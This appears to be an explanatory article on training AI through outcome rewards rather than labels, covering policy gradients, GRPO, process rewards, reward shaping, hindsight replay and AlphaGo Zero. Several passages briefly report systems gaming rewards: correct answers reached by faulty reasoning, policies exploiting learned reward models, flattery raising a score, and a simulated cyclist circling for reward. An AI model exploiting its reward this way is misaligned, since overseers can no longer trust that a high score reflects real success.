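# Training AI on outcomes instead of labelled data, and what it means for the speed of progress

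## What counts as a measure of goal achievement, and where do labels still enter?

Training improves a machine learning system by making many small changes to its weights, a large set of internal numbers. Methods differ in where these corrections come from. In supervised learning, people supply examples of correct output (a photograph with the word "cat" attached, a sentence with its translation), and training brings the system's output closer to them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system makes its own attempt, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on RL to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can do most of the scoring. People often call this learning without labelled data, which is roughly right for some systems but quite misleading for others.

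A chess program can be trained on labels or on rewards. With labels, the program sees a position together with the move a grandmaster chose. It gives a probability to every legal move, and training raises the probability of the grandmaster's. That move is a label, which is a correct answer or example of good behaviour that comes from outside the system and that the system learns to reproduce. The label doesn't depend on what the program would have played, and it stays the same even if the grandmaster blundered. With rewards, the program picks a move, the game is played to its end, and the program gets a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The reward doesn't show which moves were good, so a program that wins after three bad moves and a lucky one gets the same +1 as a program that played well throughout.

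Chess researchers have trained networks both to predict human moves and to find the best ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network that predicts the move a human made, whereas AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, looks for the best move. Searching ahead through possible continuations makes a chess program stronger, but it made Maia's predictions less accurate. The latest version, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, predicts the human's move in 57.1% of test positions. The same team also used its network design in Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, which gained over 100 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. That network also learns to copy a target, but the target is the spread of moves that an engine's search favoured while the engine played against itself,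 so no human chose them.

### Targets and scores

A system's rule for choosing what to do next is its policy, in practice a neural network that gives probabilities to actions. In chess an action is a move. In a language model it is the next token, a word or piece of a word. One complete attempt, from start to reward, is an episode: a game, say, or a written solution to a problem. A reward that depends only on the final result is an outcome reward, and a program or rule that checks a result automatically is a verifier. The rules of checkmate can serve as one, and so can a comparison with a stored answer or a suite of software tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward for a problem x and an answer y in terms of the verifier:

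R(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

In supervised learning, someone supplies a correct answer y\* for input x, and training maximises log π(y\*|x), the logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to that answer. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, uses the same formula on a very large body of text, with the next token as y\*. Engineers call this text unlabelled because nobody annotates it for this purpose. But people wrote most of it, and a web page with a worked algebra problem demonstrates algebra whether or not its author intended it to. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers often train further on examples it should imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

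In RL, the model produces its own answer y instead of learning from a given y\*, and training maximises the average of R(x, y) over the answers it produces. A label can therefore teach the model an answer it would never have found, while a score gives information only about answers it tried. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are all zero and give no information about how to solve it.

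### Scoring the result or the steps

Outcome rewards are easy to compute once a verifier exists, but they are sparse, giving one number for a whole game or for a solution thousands of tokens long. The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step given the problem and the steps before it, then adds up the scores. This shows where a mistake occurred, but it requires a person or system that can judge an unfinished argument.

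In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on people's written solutions to about 7,000 problems, which they counted as process-based because it supervises every line. They gave another copy only five worked examples, in its prompt. They had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those whose final number matched the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. The first method used hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, and the second used one to four.

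The two copies were almost equally accurate, with wrong final answers on 22.3% of test problems for the imitator and 23.5% for the model trained on outcomes. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found a faulty step in 11.4% of the imitator's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. In one problem a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model calculated six a day, then doubled it with the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day". Twelve is correct, so the solution would have earned full reward. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to flag an error and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

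Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, networks that predict a score, and found a less clear contrast. A reward model trained only on right-or-wrong labels for final answers agreed with human judgements of the individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only for mathematics. A bad step in arithmetic usually makes the result wrong, but when the task is to please a customer, a bad step such as flattery may improve the result.

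Six months later, a team at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process labels, on harder problems and with far more human effort. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. They used reward models to pick the best of many attempts, and did no RL on the model that wrote the solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels. The team noted that machines could check final answers, but that "there is no simple way to automate process supervision".

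Steps in a proof can now be labelled without human annotators, though the method is not simple. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write each step twice, once in ordinary prose and once in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Prose steps before the first failure in Lean were labelled correct, and the failing step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. A second model removed failures caused by formal syntax alone. This produced 152,005 step labels. A small model trained on them marked every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on OpenAI's human labels. The held-out proofs came from the same pipeline as the machine labels, which favours the model trained on those labels, but that model also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

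The labels contain many mistakes. When another model audited the flagged steps, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error. The training also combines supervised and reinforcement learning, which textbooks treat separately. The small model writes its own verdict on each step instead of copying the label, and a formula turns the verdict's agreement with the labels into a reward.

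Process rewards at scale generally come from this kind of trained network, which can make errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. *VeriGate* (2026) says that an outcome reward from a trustworthy verifier is reliable and hard to cheat but carries little information, while a learned process reward carries more information but can be biased.

### Rules and preferences

Some goals come with a rule that decides success. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in an agreed place, and a few lines of code extract it and compare it with 77. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, the verifier runs the code and tests whether the tenth value is 55. But nobody can write such a test for a request to explain opportunity cost, even though one explanation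 may be clearer than another.

For requests of that kind, developers ask people to compare. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. A reward model r then learns to give the chosen response y₁ a higher number than the rejected response y₂, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model confidently ranks the pair as the rater did. From then on the reward model replaces the raters, and it can score any number of new responses. This is RL from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard method for making chatbots helpful and polite. The policy never copies a rater's choice, so in the narrow sense it has no labels. But the reward is a prediction of human approval and consists of human judgement all the way down. It measures achievement of the goal only as far as the raters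 could recognise achievement when they saw it.

Lambert was in the group that named the rule-based method "RL with verifiable rewards". They had first planned to call it "RL with ground truth rewards", but changed the name because answers are not always checked against a reference answer. For example, many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers, and all of them would pass the tests.

A growing group of methods falls between the rule and the learned preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable" for rewards built from a rubric. Each prompt comes with a list of positively or negatively weighted criteria. A judge, usually another language model, decides yes or no on each, and the weighted verdicts make up the reward. *CPMobius* (2026) describes a way to do without a reference answer, which is to sample many answers from the model and treat the most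 common one as correct. This requires no outside input, but it rewards the model for agreeing with itself, even when most of its attempts share a mistake.

### What people supply

"Without human data" can refer to at least four separate things. The starting model may have random weights, or it may have been trained on a large part of what people have written. Either people or the system may supply the tasks, and either may supply the checker, which turns a result into a reward. People may also provide demonstrations of how to do the task. A developer can remove the human contribution to any one of these and keep the others.

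| | Starting model | Tasks | Checker | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | One game; self-play generates the positions | Rules and scoring of Go, programmed once | None |
| Language model trained on mathematics problems with an answer key | Pretrained on human text | Problems that people wrote or collected | Comparison with a known answer to each problem | None required in RL; many worked solutions in the pretraining text |
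| Language model trained on human ratings | Pretrained on human text, usually then fine-tuned | Prompts, mostly from people | Reward model fitted to people's comparisons | Usually model responses written by people, for fine-tuning |

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, relied on about as little human input as any well-known system, but it still needed some. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what people supplied, none of which is advice on how to play well: the complete rules, a scoring method that works on unfinished positions, a 19 × 19 input grid that matches the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing that matters.

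The mathematics model is the confusing case because developers can train it without any fine-tuning on worked solutions, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is fair to say that nobody showed that model how to reason during that stage, but an answer key is still a set of labels for the results, though not for the methods. If the key contains only the number 77, the policy has to find its own method, and it earns the same reward for a textbook method, a method no textbook contains, or two errors that cancel.

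Outcome-based training probably relies on human data more through the starting model than through the answer key. Lambert reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before its own attempts are worth scoring. That ability came mostly from human text, and an answer key adds only a few tokens per problem.

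The number of labels also doesn't show how much human work each new task adds. An answer key needs a new entry for every new problem, and a test suite needs new tests for every new program. The rules of Go, once programmed, can score every game. Lean falls in between, since it can check any formal proof but has to be given theorems to prove. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took theirs, about 17,800 of them, from public collections. If human effort limits this kind of training, the limit depends on how much work it takes to add one more checkable task. That can be a lot in a system with very few labels, and almost none in a system whose rules took experts months to write.

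## How does a score change what the system does?

A reward is a single number, and training has to turn it into small changes to a very large number of weights. When training uses a label, calculus gives these changes directly, because the label is the output that should become more probable and we can calculate from the network's formula how each weight affects that probability. A verifier such as a test suite only accepts or rejects a program. It doesn't provide a target output, and its verdict switches abruptly between pass and fail, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the other. The usual solution is the policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of actions from better-than-expected attempts and lowers the probability of actions from the others.

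### From expected reward to an update

Let θ stand for the weights and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y|x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every answer y that the policy could give to problem x. With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, J is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The gradient of J, written ∇J, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which J rises as that weight increases. A small step in the direction of the gradient improves the policy. The weights affect how probable an answer is but not what it scores, so

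∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y|x) R(x, y).

A language model can write far too many different answers for anyone to add up this sum. Sampling a few of them doesn't help yet, because the sum isn't an average over anything the policy produces. The way out is the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π. It means that ∇π = π ∇log π, and putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π_θ(y|x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

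Every term now starts with the probability of the answer, so the sum is the average of R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own answers. The training program can estimate this average by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging the resulting terms. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models that the code never multiplies by the probability π, because likely answers already appear more often in the sample.

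The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one sampled answer it changes the weights by

Δθ = α R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Supervised learning moves the weights along ∇log π_θ(y\*|x), which is the same expression with the label in place of the sampled answer and a fixed multiplier of 1. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, use this likeness to write a whole family of training methods as one formula. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in the number that multiplies each answer's gradient.

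The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The reward multiplies all of these terms equally. In the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the same reward would apply to the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and to the sound steps around it.

### Why subtracting a baseline helps

Raw rewards make updates very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and A earns 11 points while B earns 10. A single weight controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. In the standard set-up, ∇log π is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Leaving out the learning rate, the update is 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 if the policy chooses A and 10 × −0.5 = −5 if it chooses B. The average update, +0.25, is correct, but each update is at least twenty times as large, and half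 of them make A less likely even though it is the better answer.

If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, choosing A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and choosing B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25, so both samples give exactly the right update.

The number subtracted is a baseline, b. It reduces the noise without changing the average, because its total contribution is

Σ π_θ(y|x) b ∇log π_θ(y|x) = b Σ ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇(Σ π_θ(y|x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

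The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which answer the policy sampled. It may depend on the problem, and a natural choice is the expected reward for that problem. Subtracting this gives the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. When right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the baseline makes REINFORCE lower the probability of wrong answers, which would otherwise contribute nothing to the update.

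### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Training therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward. Shao and colleagues introduced a cheap one in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert calls the go-to algorithm for RL on language models. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the average reward of the group is the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

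Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, about a third as strongly.

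| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A lone success among eight attempts gets more than twice the advantage it would get in an evenly split group. It is also the least reliable evidence, because there is no second success to average it with. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses this problem in terms of signal and noise. If the lone success was a lucky guess, training still reinforces it at full strength.

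The group mean technically breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled answer, because it includes each attempt's own reward. This does little harm. Before the division, it makes the average update from a group of eight one eighth smaller without changing its direction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO, avoids this by comparing each attempt with the average of the other seven.

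GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. Generating attempts is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the attempts come from a slightly outdated policy. To handle this, GRPO uses a method from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that became standard for chatbots, and compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability when the attempt was made. Once the ratio has moved more than about 10 to 20% in the direction set by the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. A second term penalises drift from a reference model, though Lambert reports that developers often weaken or drop it when a verifier supplies the reward.

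In the first test of GRPO, Shao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 attempts at each. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. A trained reward model supplied the rewards, so GRPO doesn't need a verifier, although it is now usually used with one.

### When every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. Either way the problem contributes no gradient, and the computing time spent on the attempts is wasted. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

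1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, 8 attempts have an over 99% chance of giving a mixed result (at least one success and one failure) when p = 0.5. That chance falls to 57% at p = 0.1 and only about 8% at p = 0.01. Larger groups help most when the problem is moderately hard. Going from 8 attempts to 16 cuts the chance that they all fail from 43% to 18.5% (*I-SDPO*, 2026) at p = 0.1, but only from 92% to 85% at p = 0.01. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a problem with p = 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average to produce the first mixed result, and 229 for a 90% chance of one.

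Li and colleagues also measured the waste in a real training run, in which a 7-billion-weight mathematics model made eight attempts at each of 256 problems per batch. Early in training, the share of problems with no correct attempt peaked near 95%. The share of attempts that contributed to the gradient stayed below 60% throughout, and fell to about 20% by the thousandth update as the model came to solve many of the problems every time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the low point of another experiment.

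Problems on which every attempt fails seem to matter a lot. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of models saved during training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of these problems and relative performance. That doesn't prove that the missing gradients from these problems held the models back, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

Developers can avoid some of the waste by choosing problems better. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several methods, including DAPO, which replaces groups of attempts that all received the same reward with new samples, and GRESO, which predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them. Li and colleagues object that dropping hard problems removes the ones the model can learn most from. They keep the total number of attempts fixed but move some from easy problems to hard ones, giving a single problem as many as 93.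 They estimate the value of an update as roughly p(1 − p)², where p is the model's success rate on a problem, so the value is highest when the model succeeds a third of the time. Their method raised the share of useful gradients by 20 to 40% and average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Dividing the attempts equally would have needed about twice the computing power for the same result.

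Another approach, used in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to give hard problems larger updates. With this method, the model kept finding at least one correct answer to more of its training problems than it did with GRPO or RLOO. But a problem with no correct attempts still gives no gradient.

### Assigning credit to single steps

Even in a mixed group, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. In chess, too, a win reinforces any blunders along with the good moves. Blunders occur more often in lost games than in won ones, so this corrects itself over thousands of games. It takes that many to separate the effect of one move from the effects of the others. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

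A value function makes this faster. For a state s, such as a chess position or a half-written solution, V(s) is the reward that the policy can expect from there on. A second network usually learns to predict it. One can then judge a step by how much it changes the prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s′ is the next state, r is any reward received on the way, γ is a discount on later rewards, and δ is the temporal-difference residual. Developers of language models usually set γ to 1. Suppose the value function gives a chess position +0.6, then gives the new position +0.1 after the program's move and the opponent's reply. No reward has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Training makes the move less likely, whether or not the program later wins.

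Temporal-difference learning trains the value function on the same residual. A negative δ suggests that V(s) was too high, so training lowers it towards r + γV(s′). The predictions start as guesses, but the last position before checkmate is followed by a real result. Once the network has learned the value of that position, it can use it to learn the value of the position before, and so on back towards the opening. The network can also be updated after every move, without waiting for the game to end.

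The weakness is that the credit is only as good as the prediction. If V is wrong, δ can punish a good move. Using the actual final reward avoids this bias but brings back the noise from all the later moves. Many systems compromise with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the residuals of the current and later steps with shrinking weights:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the current step counts. At λ = 1, with γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(s). Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a typical setting for language models.

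PPO uses a value function in this way, and GRPO was designed to work without one. The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Shao and colleagues add that it is hard to train accurately for every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO avoids both problems, but it does not assign separate credit to each step. Developers can restore some of this step-level credit with the process rewards described in the previous section. In the version that Shao and colleagues tested, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the current step and all later ones.

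### When success almost never happens by chance

None of these methods can reinforce a success that never occurs. Most systems find their first successes through randomness. A language model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, and many game-playing and robotics programs choose a random action some of the time. This works if a random attempt has a fair chance of succeeding.

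*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy task that gives a system almost no successes to learn from. The system sees a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and a target row. Each action flips one bit, an episode lasts n actions, and the reward is −1 at every step until the rows match. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows, and an episode passes through at most 14 of them, so a policy that ignores the target succeeds at most once in about 585 episodes. With 40 bits it succeeds at most once in about 27 billion. A person who knew the rule could solve either version immediately. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a common remedy, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, wouldn't help here because there are too many states to visit.

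#### Reward shaping

Another remedy is to reward progress. In the bit-flipping task, a reward for each newly matching bit would make learning easy. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and doing it carelessly can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theory of shaping recount the case of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its destination but not penalised for riding away from it.

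Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If γ is 1, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel when the bonuses are added up, which leaves the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, and every attempt from the same starting point receives the same total bonus. The policy that was best before is therefore still best. A cyclist who rides in a circle gains on the way out exactly what is lost on the way back. (With a discount below 1 the same argument holds for discounted totals.) Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless one knows more about the task, a bonus of any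 other form may make an inferior policy look best.

The formula resembles the temporal-difference residual, with Φ in place of V. A good potential function gives the system in advance what a value function would have to learn, so someone has to know the task well enough to write the potential function. The theorem covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success-or-failure reward in three simulated robot tasks with rewards based on an object's distance from its target. Neither algorithm they tried solved any of the tasks. In some runs the robot arm learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy early pushes moved it the wrong way and reduced the reward. They remark that designing a shaped reward that works may be little easier than programming the behaviour directly.

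#### Learning from the goal that was reached

Hindsight experience replay needs no such design. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows the player how to hit that spot. In the method, the policy receives the goal as part of its input. After an episode that aimed for goal g and ended in state s, the training program stores the episode once with the original goal and again with s as the goal, so the second copy contains a success. Over time the policy learns to reach many different states, and it can then reach goals that it has never achieved in training.

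In the bit-flipping task, a standard algorithm called DQN, which learns the value of each action by temporal differences, solved rows of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. The robot tasks were pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. On its own, the standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of these, but with hindsight replay it solved all three almost perfectly. In training for the third task, the researchers started half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper, but they later found a way to train without this help. A real robot managed this task in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with small random errors in the box's position.

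Relabelling worked best with four or eight relabelled copies of each step. Above eight, results got worse because too little of the data still had its original goal. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar balance when they added the method to AlphaZero, where the number of relabelled samples affected performance more than anything else they varied. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied the idea to policy gradients. On 8-bit rows, one version reached an excellent policy more than 400 batches sooner than the same kind of method without hindsight, but it got worse with further training.

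Hindsight replay works only if a failed attempt reaches some other goal and a program can identify that goal. A robot arm always leaves the box somewhere, and the simulator records where. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem rarely solves another known problem, which may be why language model developers rely more on choosing problems of suitable difficulty.

### Turning successes into examples

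A system can also turn its best attempts into labels and learn from them by ordinary supervised training. This is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed for the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. It uses a fast neural network, the apprentice, and a slow expert, which is the same network with the help of tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations. Each round has four steps:

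1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for a good move in each position.
3. The apprentice trains to predict what the expert preferred.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round of search, which makes the expert stronger too.

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration produced stronger players sooner, and repeated runs differed little. An apprentice that learned how the search had divided its effort among all the moves was about 50 Elo points stronger than one that learned only the chosen move, even though the two were about equally good at predicting that move. Training on the division of effort penalises the apprentice only slightly for confusing two moves that are nearly as good as each other. The final program started with only the rules of Hex. It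 won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-written rules for discarding bad moves, when both ran the same number of simulations. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. Newer versions of MoHex were stronger, but Anthony and colleagues couldn't obtain them.

With language models, the expert can be as simple as the policy plus a verifier. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model learned this way from its own correct solutions. STaR, a 2022 method, trained models on their own correct reasoning, and Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes it as close to a policy gradient in effect. If the attempts come from the current model, training only on the correct ones is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, because it multiplies the gradients of correct attempts by 1 and those of wrong attempts by 0. Developers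 also combine expert iteration with RL, as the Chinese company Zhipu did for its GLM-4.5 model.

Because expert iteration has no baseline, in the group with two correct attempts out of eight it trains on the two and discards the other six, so nothing directly lowers the probability of the mistakes in them. If all eight are correct, it trains on all eight, while GRPO changes nothing. If all eight are wrong, neither method has anything to learn from, unless the expert can find an answer the policy would not have found by itself. Search can do that in Hex, because the rules let a program try out a move and see what follows.

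## How did game programs learn without human games?

Gerald Tesauro wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, using temporal differences to train a value function. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) reported that the program reached a strong intermediate level starting from random weights and a plain description of the board. It came very close to the world's best players only after he added hand-crafted features, inputs that describe a position in terms a person has chosen. The 1993 version trained on 1.5 million games, according to an encyclopedia article, *TD-Gammon*.

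The same method worked much less well for Go. NeuroGo and RLGO, which preceded AlphaGo, learned from self-play by temporal differences but reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver and colleagues' paper on AlphaGo Zero. The first versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started from human games. One network learned to predict expert moves and then improved by policy gradient. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and put tree search inside the training loop, much as Anthony and colleagues did for Hex in the same year.

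### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability to each possible move (361 points on the board, plus passing). The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs are meaningless at first because the weights are random.

Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and steps through imagined moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. At every step it takes the move a with the highest value of

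Q(s, a) + k P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the network's probability for move a, N(s, a) is the number of times earlier simulations tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. Q(s, a) is the average of the network's values for the positions that simulations reached after trying a, and k is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value counts toward the average for each move that led there.

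Suppose k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the 80 simulations that tried it had an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but the four simulations that tried it averaged 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.5. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps doing well, it may end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. The search's output, π, is each move's share of the simulations, so B's probability would rise from the network's 0.1 to 0.75.

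The search usually picks stronger moves than the network alone, because a move that looks good at first may look bad once the network evaluates the position five moves later. Near the end of the game, the search also relies partly on actual scores, because simulations that reach the end use the real result instead of a prediction.

The program then plays a move. For the first 30 moves it chooses at random in proportion to π, which produces varied games, and after that it takes the move with the most simulations. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network gives a very low probability. The game ends when both sides pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. Every position goes into the training data with its search result π and the game's outcome z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win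 and −1 otherwise.

Training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves a.

- The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted v = 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss.
- The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the example, it pushes the probability of move B from 0.1 towards 0.75.
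- The third term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, c = 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

The winner appears only in the first term. In REINFORCE, a win raises the probability of every move the winner made. Here, if the program plays a blunder that got 5% of the simulations, the target for that move is 5% whether the program wins or loses. The result affects move choice indirectly, by improving v, which guides later searches. Tree search therefore does much of the credit assignment that a policy gradient does by averaging over many games. It also supplies a target for all 362 moves in every position, while the result is a single win or loss for the whole game. The search takes up to 1,600 network evaluations per move.

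After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games. The cycle repeats with a stronger search, which gives better training targets.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the original match. Some people took this pace as a sign of how fast AI in general might improve, an argument discussed in a later section.

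After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it could handle territory and the survival of groups of stones. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

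Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. It picked the professional's move in 54.3% of test positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless defeated the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training, so, as with Maia in chess, the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player. According to the main text of the paper, the human-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the paper's table shows a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177.

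A second AlphaGo Zero run trained a network twice as deep for about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The trained program then played a match against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won the match 89–11.

The results show that human games weren't necessary for superhuman Go, but neither match isolates the effect of leaving them out. Master also used hand-crafted features and rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end to help judge a position. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design. In a comparison of designs trained on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and prediction in one network added about another 600.

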